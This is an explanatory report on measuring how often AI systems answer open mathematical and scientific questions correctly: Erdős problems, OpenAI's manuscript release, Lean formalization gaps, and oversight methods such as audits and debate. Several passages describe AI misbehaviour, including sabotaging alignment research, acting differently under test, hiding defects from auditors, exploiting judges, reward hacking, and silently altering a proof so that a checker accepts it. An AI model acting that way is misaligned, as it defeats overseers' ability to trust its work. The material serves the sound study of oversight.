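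Passing is much weaker evidence. The likelihood ratio of a pass is $1/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the share of wrong sets that the check catches. Suppose only 1% of sets are entirely correct. If the check catches 80% of the wrong ones, a set that passes has about a 5% chance of being entirely correct. If it catches 99%, the chance is about 50%. You can't tell from the system's consistency which figure applies, because a wrong set that passes looks the same as a correct one. Testers have to measure $t$ on known wrong answers, and measure it again whenever developers train the system to be more consistent, since that training can remove contradictions without correcting the errors.

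## What experts found when they checked AI answers to open problems

Consistency checks can expose some of a system's errors, but people who can follow the arguments are usually needed to find out how many of its answers are correct. In mathematics, experts have checked enough answers to open problems to give some observed success rates. These rates are low and hard to compare, partly because they are based on different definitions of success.

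### Success rates on Erdős problems

The best-documented rates of correct answers are for problems posed by Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website and labels as open or solved. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Tony Feng and 23 co-authors (2026) had a research agent based on Google's Gemini try 700 problems labeled open. An AI checker passed 212 of the answers, and mathematicians who graded those reached a clear verdict on 200.

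| Experts' verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid argument, but not for the problem Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Valid answer to the problem Erdős meant | 13 | 6.5% |

The AI checker's precision was 31.5% if any valid argument counts, but only 6.5% if the answer has to address the intended problem. Most of the valid arguments didn't address it, typically because the agent had read the wording in a way that made the problem easy.

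According to *From Solvers to Research*, five of the 13 were seemingly new solutions that the agent found by itself, and the other eight problems already had solutions in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts only four new solutions. The success rate is 1.9% if all 13 count, 0.7% if five do and 0.6% if four do. The experts didn't grade the 488 answers that the AI checker had rejected, so some of those may also be correct.

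Formal proofs need little grading by experts because software can check them. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, gave an agent open problems already written in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, and accepted only proofs that Lean could check. The agent solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a database of number patterns.

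| Problems tried | What counted as a success | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 700 Erdős problems labeled open | Experts accept the answer, even if a solution already existed | 13 (1.9%) |
| The same 700 | Experts accept it and it seems to be new | 5 (0.7%) |
| 353 Erdős problems stated in Lean | Lean accepts a proof | 9 (2.5%) |
| 492 conjectures about number sequences | Lean accepts a proof | 44 (8.9%) |
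| 68 harder Erdős problems, September 2026 | Lean accepts a proof | 2 (3%) |

The last row is GPT-6 Astra's result on Adamczewski and Bloom's set. Comparing it with the 9 of 353 could understate how much AI systems have improved, because Adamczewski and Bloom chose harder problems, and did so after other systems had already solved some of the easier ones. Two successes are also too few to give a precise rate. For a random sample of 68, they would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%.

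The denominators differ in other ways. Tsoukalas and colleagues could use only problems that someone had stated in Lean, and some subjects are easier to state in Lean than others. The 700 in the Gemini study include every problem that was wrongly labeled open, so *From Solvers to Research* warns against treating 13 in 700 as a rate of successful proofs. Effort per problem also varied, and a system solves more problems when it gets more attempts.

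Some announcements don't say how many problems the AI attempted. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented a selection of ten results on long-standing problems. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost of each at under $2,000 but didn't mention how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without a solution. If one attempt in ten succeeded, each solution would have cost up to $20,000, counting the failed attempts. Collecting announcements from many groups doesn't reveal the number of failures either. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey that lists dozens of papers in which AI helped to settle an open problem, cautions that some may turn out to be wrong or to repeat earlier work, and that its list is not a definitive count.

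### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 is much larger. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families. According to Free Press Journal, a family can contain a main result and its consequences, companion arguments or alternative proofs. The average result used as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

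The 372 families of results equal about 9% of the 4,000 problems posed, but this isn't a success rate. OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved other problems as well. A family also needn't correspond to exactly one problem, and nobody has confirmed that all the results are correct. About 42% of the main results had formal proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, that is about 156 results, or 4% of the problems posed.

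It is also unclear what the 4,000 problems were. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected the model had written some of them. These were very specific or went against what experts believed, and the mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, many of the problems were open only because nobody had posed them before. Solving those would be weak evidence that the model can solve problems that people have tried and failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, which would help others judge how hard the set was.

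OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the company released neither the prompts nor the computing time for each problem, and Sutherland says people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model themselves.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists the changes as repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and an updated citation.

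Three in 722 is 0.4%, which would be an excellent error rate for research papers. But it is only the share of manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew after one day. Let $e$ be the share of manuscripts with an error serious enough for withdrawal, $c$ the share that someone has checked carefully, and $d$ the probability that a careful check finds the error. If the checked manuscripts are typical of the rest, then

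$$\text{share withdrawn} = e \times c \times d$$

Nobody outside OpenAI knows $c$ or $d$, and the error rate depends heavily on both.

| Manuscripts checked carefully | Error rate if checkers find every error | Error rate if they find half |
|---|---|---|
| All 722 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 30 | 10% | 20% |

Press reports differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found it in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. Outside experts could have read only a few manuscripts in a day, compared with hundreds for an internal audit.

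Even a complete check would leave the rate uncertain, because all three withdrawals come from one sign error. If no other manuscripts had relied on the one containing that error, OpenAI would have withdrawn only one paper. The rate also depends on whether revisions are included. A wrong proof that OpenAI could repair counts as a revision, although it would have misled a reader who trusted it. Including all 14 revisions raises the figure to 17 in 722, or 2.4%, but some of those changes only made a paper clearer.

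The manuscripts with formal proofs should have far fewer errors of this kind, so a single rate for the whole release describes neither group well. An OpenAI representative said that about half of the results were released without full verification. If all three withdrawn manuscripts belong to that half, about 0.8% of it was withdrawn, and the same uncertainty about $c$ and $d$ applies to this figure.

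Experts have so far offered only impressions. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors that may be serious. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, found seven relevant, and noted that only one had been checked in Lean. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Poor writing makes errors harder to find, which lowers $d$, although it doesn't make a proof wrong.

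OpenAI had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about how to publish the results. Engadget said the panel had confirmed the results, but Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the panel said its participation was not a validation. A random audit of the kind used to measure a checker's precision would be more informative than any of these reactions. Probably about 216 main results lack a formal proof, and experts would need to grade perhaps 60 of them, chosen at random.

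### What a formal proof guarantees

Lean checks every step of a proof, so it would reject a sign error of the kind that invalidated the three manuscripts. But it guarantees only the statement as written in Lean, and only if the proof is complete. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) points out that a collection of Lean files can run without errors while its main theorem depends on a step marked "sorry", a keyword that tells Lean to accept something unproved. The theorem can also be weaker than the claim in the accompanying paper. A "sorry" is easy to find because Lean can list everything a theorem depends on, but deciding whether the Lean statement means the same as the paper's takes judgment.

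People often make mistakes when translating theorems into Lean, even when they are careful. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated the main theorems of 50 papers by hand and reviewed the results. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search for mistranslations, and checked their reports. Eleven of the 50 translations (22%) contained mistakes. In another seven cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which its theorem was false. FormalConjectures, a larger collection of 3,604 Lean statements, had received 511 corrections by October 2026, or 14% of the statements if each correction was to a different one.

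Misstated problems matter more when the base rate is low. Suppose an AI system tries 1,000 open problems written in Lean, of which 140 are misstated. It solves 2% of the correctly stated problems, which is about 17. If the errors accidentally made a tenth of the misstated problems easy, it also solves those 14. Lean correctly accepts all 31 proofs as valid, but only 55% of them answer the intended question. If the errors made half of the misstated problems easy, the share falls to 20%.

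Experts can limit this check to the solved problems. They have to read 31 statements and any definitions these rely on, but not the proofs, which would usually take much more work. In one large Lean project on Brownian motion, the main theorem depends on 227 definitions and results, and *LeanReviewBench* (2026) describes a tool that picks out the 14 whose meaning someone needs to check. A surprisingly easy proof is also a sign that the formal statement may be flawed. The Decoder reports that the agents in Tsoukalas and colleagues' study were good at exposing such flaws.

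*LeanReviewBench* gives an example from OpenAI's release. One manuscript requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex (a shape built from triangles), but the Lean version leaves out "two-dimensional", as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges. An omission like this is harmful if the missing condition described something the theorem says exists, because the Lean theorem is then weaker than the paper's. If the condition was an assumption, leaving it out makes the Lean theorem stronger, because it covers more cases.

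Sometimes the original problem has no exact statement to compare with. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, describes the first Erdős problem that people regarded as fully solved by AI without human help. Kevin Barreto ran the two systems involved, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle, and the result was a proof in Lean. The problem asks how large the gap $a+b-n$ can be if

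$$a!\,b! \text{ divides } n!\,(a+b-n)!$$

Read literally, the problem has a trivial answer. If $a = n$, both sides are $n!\,b!$ and the gap is $b$, which can be as large as you like. Erdős can't have meant that, so the solution adds a condition that keeps both $a$ and $b$ below $n$ by a fixed proportion. It then shows that gaps of about any chosen multiple of $\log n$ occur infinitely often. Lean can confirm this theorem, but not whether Erdős would have chosen the added condition. Tao also noticed that the same argument gives much larger gaps, so the theorem is a correct answer but not the best one.

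### The Yang–Mills dispute

A disagreement over OpenAI's Yang–Mills result concerns the same issue, with higher stakes. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in a precise mathematical sense and has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof, which it said settled the existence part.

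OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five physicists, who said, according to Hindustan Times, that they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. The committee later released the Lean code with an assessment and affirmed the result. Critics replied that the theorem was not the one required for the prize. In the official description of the problem, Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten say that it is not enough to approximate the theory by simpler ones and show that some sequence of the approximations has a limit. Other arguments must also establish that the limit has the required properties, such as the mass gap. The critics say that OpenAI's proof shows that a limit exists but doesn't establish these properties.

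The committee assessed whether the proof is correct, while the critics dispute what it proves, so the two positions are mostly compatible. If the critics have described the theorem accurately, it doesn't settle the existence part of the prize problem, even though Lean has checked the proof. The theorem could still be important, but counting it as a solution to the prize problem would be the same mistake as counting all 63 valid arguments in the Gemini study as solutions.

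### Whether the paper contains the same proof

A formal proof can also be correct while the paper it accompanies is wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another Clay prize problem, by proving that the equations for fluid flow can start from a smooth state and break down in finite time. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version. The Clay Institute called the problem "apparently" solved and said the proof still needed review.

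Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two versions and found that they differ. They first show with a small example how this can happen. Take the claim that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1$$

The statement about $p(x)$ is true because $p(x) = (x-1)^2(x+1)$. GPT-6 Astra was given a wrong proof, which factors $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked to write that argument in Lean. It returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors instead. Anyone who took the Lean proof as a check on the written proof would have concluded that the written proof was correct.

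AI systems can change a proof's reasoning when they translate it into Lean, because they write a version, test it, and revise it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process checks whether the reasoning stayed the same, and if the original argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by changing it.

One difference between the paper and Lean versions of the Navier–Stokes proof is in an estimate for the solution of an auxiliary equation with a given function $F$ on one side. The paper claims that controlling $m+4$ derivatives of $F$ is enough to control $m$ derivatives of the solution. The corresponding Lean theorem is weaker because it requires control of $m+5$ derivatives of $F$. The requirements differ because the two versions sum different infinite series. The paper's terms shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency and the Lean version's like the inverse fourth, which requires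 one more derivative.

A second, larger difference comes later in the proof, where both versions need a limit on how much the pressure contributes near the edge of a large region. The Lean version proves a different limit by a different argument, which also depends on how quickly the velocity varies from place to place. Bastounis and colleagues found both differences with help from GPT-6 Astra and then checked them by hand. They expect there are more.

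They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does represent a solution, as Hindustan Times reports, and OpenAI says its model may have produced two distinct proofs. A weaker estimate can be enough for the final theorem, and Lean has confirmed that the steps in the formal version follow logically. So the mismatch hardly affects whether the main theorem is true, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the paper's intermediate results in other work. The estimate with $m+4$ derivatives, for example, is supported only by the written argument.

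Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is extremely hard in general. Deciding what an ambiguous mathematical text means can require solving problems that no computer program can solve in every case, including some harder than the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops). This worst-case result rules out a program that translates every possible text faithfully, but their own comparison shows that people can check particular passages, though slowly.

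Reading the Lean proof instead of the paper is possible but unpleasant. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's collection with mathlib, the main library of human-written Lean proofs. Intermediate claims normally shorten a proof, because a result proved once can be reused. They lengthened 40% of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 13% of those in mathlib. Human readers also use intermediate claims to see how a proof works, so unnecessary ones are likely to make the argument harder to follow.

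### Whether the result is new

Lean can't check whether someone has already proved a theorem. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports. On his website, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed, and the researchers withdrew the claim.

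The solutions were correct, so checking the mathematics would not have revealed the mistake. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, two of the mathematicians who ran these searches, describe them in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They say that "open" in practice means roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and not found one. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the 1,105 listed problems were labeled open. GPT-5 also found notable partial progress in the literature on ten more problems and helped correct a misprint in the statement of another. These results are useful, but they measure how well GPT-5 searches the literature.

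Even a small number of mislabeled problems can account for a large share of the apparent successes, because those problems are much easier. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 problems labeled open already have solutions in the literature. If a system finds or reproduces solutions to 20% of those 50 and solves 1% of the 950 truly open problems, it will have 10 successes on the mislabeled problems and 9.5 on the open ones. About half of its successes will not be new, although only 5% of the labels were wrong. In the Gemini study, eight of the 13 successes were on problems with known solutions.

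Some earlier solutions are in places where few researchers would look. GPT-5.2 Pro proved Erdős problem 397 in January 2026, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records that the problem had appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. In other cases, it is harder to say how new a solution is. The solution of problem 728 uses ideas similar to those in a paper by the mathematician Carl Pomerance, who extended his own method to reach similar results after hearing about the solution. The exact theorem was new, but an expert who had looked at the problem might have found it quickly.

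*OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems, dropped one problem after a second review found the answer in the literature. It dropped another because the audit found a counterexample to the claimed solution, and it moved four problems from its open list after people settled them in 2026. It also rejected a version of Vaught's conjecture, a famous problem in logic, because the usual wording follows trivially from the continuum hypothesis, an assumption that the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute. A system could have "solved" that version by assuming the hypothesis. These reviews make the count of open problems more accurate, but they have to continue for as long as people use the collection.

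### Expert audits in empirical science

Empirical science has no equivalent of Lean, so experts have to check claims one at a time. The most informative audit so far is of Kosmos, an Edison Scientific system that takes a research goal and a dataset and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it reads about 1,500 papers, writes about 42,000 lines of code, and produces a report in which each statement cites a paper or a piece of code. Independent scientists assessed 102 statements from three of these reports, and Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues, who built Kosmos, published the audit in 2025.

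| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim about the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis or interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The overall accuracy of 79.4% depends on the mix of statements. If half of a report's statements were interpretations and the rest were split evenly between the other two types, the same accuracy by type would give 71% overall. Someone reading a report for an answer to an open question will care most about the interpretations, because they are the claims about what the data mean. Interpretations were the least accurate type, and only 19 were checked, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 80%.

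"Accurate" also means something different in each row. Scientists can check a data analysis by repeating it and a claim about the literature by reading the papers, so both have something close to an answer key. But a reproducible analysis can still be misleading if the data are biased or the effect is due to chance. To check an interpretation, the experts had to judge whether the evidence supported it, and they could be wrong for the same reasons as the system.

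If a conclusion depends on five data analysis results, each 85.5% likely to be accurate, and the errors are independent, all five will be accurate only about 46% of the time. Errors within one report are probably not independent, since a mistake in preparing the data would affect every later analysis. With only three reports in the audit, a few such mistakes could change the overall figure considerably.

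Mitchener and colleagues also describe seven discoveries by Kosmos. Three reproduce findings from unpublished or recently posted manuscripts that the system had not accessed during its run, and four are new contributions. The three reproductions are similar to First Proof's unpublished problems in that people had reached the answers independently. But Mitchener and colleagues chose the seven discoveries as highlights, so these examples don't show how often a run produces a real discovery.

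Laboratory experiments can test a hypothesis more directly than an expert's opinion can. In 2025, Juraj Gottweis and colleagues at Google reported that their AI co-scientist had suggested existing drugs as treatments for acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, and that several inhibited leukemia cells in the laboratory at doses patients could receive. Experts had selected which suggestions to test, so the success rate depends on their choices as well as the system's suggestions. Laboratory success is also weak evidence that a drug will help patients, since many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish later fail.

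Interpreting such a result requires knowing how often other plausible drugs pass the same test. If 5% of them inhibit the cells, a system whose suggestions pass 50% of the time has clearly added something, but it has added little if experts choosing without it also succeed 50% of the time. Researchers can measure this by testing the system's suggestions and the comparison drugs under the same conditions, without telling the laboratory staff which are which. They don't need to know how many of the suggestions would work in patients.

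The co-scientist's explanation of how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria matched a finding that José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had not yet published. New Scientist later reported that the team had given the system one of their papers from 2023, which already described how these elements use the tails of viruses to spread. The hypothesis was correct, but the system had less to work out on its own than the first reports suggested.

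## Using these methods to oversee AI systems

A publisher can withdraw a mathematical result that turns out to be wrong, as OpenAI did with three of its manuscripts. Mistakes can be harder to undo when people rely on an AI system's answers to decide whether another AI system is safe to release. AI agents already do some research on AI safety, and much of that research concerns open questions, such as whether a training method makes a model honest or only makes its lies harder to notice.

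*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Setting aside the possibilities that the agents sabotage the research or that nobody finds a solution, the paper argues that the plan could still fail because the research could look convincing but contain errors that nobody notices. Developers would know if the search for a solution had simply failed, but with undetected errors they would release a dangerous system, believing they had shown it to be safe.

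As with other open questions, nobody knows what share of AI agents' research is sound before anyone checks it, and agents can produce research faster than experts can read it. A model that can tell tests from real use may behave differently in each, so its accuracy in tests may not carry over. It is difficult to keep a capable model from noticing a test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) told their agents about the evaluation, partly because hiding it is becoming infeasible.

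### What random audits can show

Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 pieces of research, and experts audit 100 of them, chosen at random, and find no defects. The rule of three approximates the highest error rate consistent with a sample that has no errors. Here, it gives a defect rate below about 3% with 95% confidence, so up to about 30 of the 1,000 outputs could be defective.

If auditors notice only half of all defects, the limit doubles to about 6%, or 60 outputs. For $n$ audits and auditors who notice a share $d$ of defects, it is

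$$\text{highest plausible defect rate} \approx \frac{3}{n\,d}$$

| Share of defects that auditors notice | Highest plausible defect rate | Defective outputs among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3% | 30 |
| Half | 6% | 60 |
| A quarter | 12% | 120 |
| A tenth | 30% | 300 |

The audit requires an estimate of $d$, the share of defects that auditors find, but not a base rate. Testers can estimate $d$ by planting defects and counting how many the auditors find. If they find 10 of 20, $d$ could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, which puts the limit between 4% and 11%. Planted defects may also be easier to notice than real ones, in which case even 11% would be too low.

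The formula doesn't include the total number of outputs. If the agents produce 10,000 outputs and experts still audit 100, noticing half of the defects, the limit stays at 6%, but 6% of the outputs is now 600. A safety decision may also depend on many outputs. If it depends on 20, each with an independent 6% chance of being defective, there is a 71% chance that at least one is defective.

Experts can choose which outputs to audit after the agents have finished, so the agents can't treat those outputs differently. The audit covers real work, which removes the difference between tests and real use. But an agent that deliberately hid defects could make all of them hard to find, and a value of $d$ measured on accidental errors would be too high. Scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check, is largely an attempt to raise $d$ without using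 more expert time.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can already check. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes her design, in which a non-expert uses an oversight method to supervise a model, and an expert who took no part then evaluates the result. A better method brings the result closer to what expert supervision would have achieved. The approach is called sandwiching because the model's ability is between the non-expert's and the expert's.

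The first results were encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with an unreliable AI assistant before answering questions. These participants did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than people who worked without it, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. It made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Using the AI's confidence to decide how to combine human and AI ratings also gave better results than either alone.

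That gain may be small when the AI is already better than the people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), simply combining the two sets of judgments raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. The AI was wrong and the people were right on 8.9% of the items, so a perfect rule for when to believe the people could have added at most 8.9 points.

All of these experiments used known answers or expert judgments as the answer key. To apply the results to open questions, we have to assume that a method that helps non-experts with questions experts can settle will also help experts with questions nobody has settled. This is a big assumption, because the non-experts lacked knowledge that an assistant could find for them, while the knowledge needed to answer an open question may not exist yet.

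Experts who can't answer a question may still be able to rule out some answers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such judgments, called complementary labels, for tasks beyond any single expert. A heart specialist, for example, may be unable to diagnose a patient but know that the heart isn't the problem. Suppose each question has $K$ options, and the expert is equally likely to rule out any of the wrong ones. If the AI system chooses the ruled-out option on a share $q$ of the questions, then

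$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - (K-1)\,q$$

With ten options and a $q$ of 4%, the system is right 64% of the time. This estimate requires no known correct answers, but it is less precise than one from a full answer key. With 1,000 questions, its margin of error is about 11 percentage points, compared with 3 for an answer key. The method also needs a fixed list of options, which few open research questions have.

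### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue about the answer to a question while a person judges who is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One system writes the code, and the other claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing through it, and the second disputes one step of the trace. They continue until they disagree only about which version of a software library is in use, which a person can check without understanding the rest of the code.

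Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power can correctly decide very hard problems through debate, if both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters' computing power is limited, which creates the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many difficult subclaims, at least one of which is false. Her opponent may know there is a flaw somewhere but be unable to find it, and then the judge can't find it either. This happened in experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020.

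Early experiments on debate between language models had mixed results. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when there was no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. Some of the benefit in the first study probably came from debaters quoting the text, but debaters on an open question have no text from which to quote the answer.

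*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges that could see everything. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. The baseline was consultancy, in which the first model defends its solution with no critic. In three of the five model pairings, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions that it rejected stayed about the same. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

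Elasky and colleagues think debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. They consider this a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. Testing the first condition requires questions with known answers.

If a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that a judge passes from 30% to 20%, the improvement would do little at a low base rate. Suppose the judge passes 90% of correct answers, and only 1% of all answers are correct. The share of passed answers that are correct would then rise only from 2.9% to 4.3%.

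Debate may help people more than it helps AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then asked them to choose again.

| Judge and format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
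|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one AI expert arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The improvement among people who saw a debate is unlikely to be due to chance, but they started well below the 50% expected from guessing, unlike the people who heard from one expert. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and if that many people guessed, they would score 57.6% or more about 9% of the time. So the debates corrected some misconceptions, but it isn't clear that they made people more accurate than guessing would.

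Carro and colleagues also had groups of AI judges discuss a debate before voting. When the judges were all alike, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer adopted the right one. The pattern reversed in more diverse groups.

Developers can also train models through debate by rewarding the debater that convinces the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player proposes a solution, a second criticizes it, the first replies, and a judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe their results as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the developers wanted) compared with standard training on AI feedback. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which training raised accuracy in mathematics but taught debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Error rates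 measured for a judge before training may therefore underestimate its error rates afterwards.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a version of debate that makes obfuscated arguments less effective. It has a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob.

1. Alice breaks her main claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice chooses one probability and says whether it is too high or too low.
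4. They debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument. If she has hidden a false step where neither of them can find it, he can give low probabilities to her subclaims, and she can't reliably say which of those probabilities is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob who uses about as much computing power as a dishonest Alice can win against her on average.

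An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the probability of the main claim. If an argument has 100 essential steps with independent errors, and Bob gives each step a probability of 99% instead of 100%, the probability that the whole argument is right falls to 37%. Many long mathematical proofs may be unstable. The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they are right or wrong, which lowers its sensitivity but keeps its specificity high. This tradeoff is sensible when most answers are wrong, although it could exclude some of the most interesting correct ones.

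Instead of relying on an answer key, the method assumes that people judge the simplest claims correctly. As with peer prediction, the theorem describes an equilibrium that real training may not reach. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the theorem wrong, and three of its authors later found and fixed the error.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) calculates the theoretical minimum number of bits of a debate that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, and finds that very few can be enough even for complex problems. In practice, the debate itself may not need to be long either. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and kept only the first critique, the judges did about as well.

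### Weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard generalization

People may be able to train a strong system with imperfect answers if it learns what the answers have in common instead of copying the mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tests this with a weak model in place of the human supervisor. The weak model labels a set of questions, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

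$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model's ceiling} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the strong model reaches 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, and the ceiling is 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5.

Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes a 2026 attempt to have AI agents improve such methods. Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached a PGR (performance gap recovered) of 0.23.

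Copies of Anthropic's Claude model then worked on the problem for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical. The agents had a clear score to improve, which is unusual in research on open questions.

Calculating a PGR requires an answer key. Without one, testers can see only how often the strong model disagrees with its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and the strong model disagrees with it on 30%. The strong model's accuracy could be anything from 30%, if it is wrong in every disagreement, to 90%, if it is right in every disagreement.

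*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also warns that the strong model's original training data implicitly contain human supervision. The weak labels may therefore only elicit what the model already learned from those data. This can't happen for an open question, so the published results could overstate how well the method would work on one.

Easy-to-hard generalization uses correct labels for easier questions instead of poor labels for hard ones. *EnsemW2S* (2025) trains several weak models on questions that people can label, combines them into a better supervisor, and uses it to train a stronger model for harder questions. It reports significant improvements, including on unfamiliar data. But in Canavan and colleagues' experiment with malicious commands, a probe trained on easy labeled questions worked much better with one model than another. Testers can measure such differences only on hard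 questions whose answers they know.

### Scaling laws for oversight

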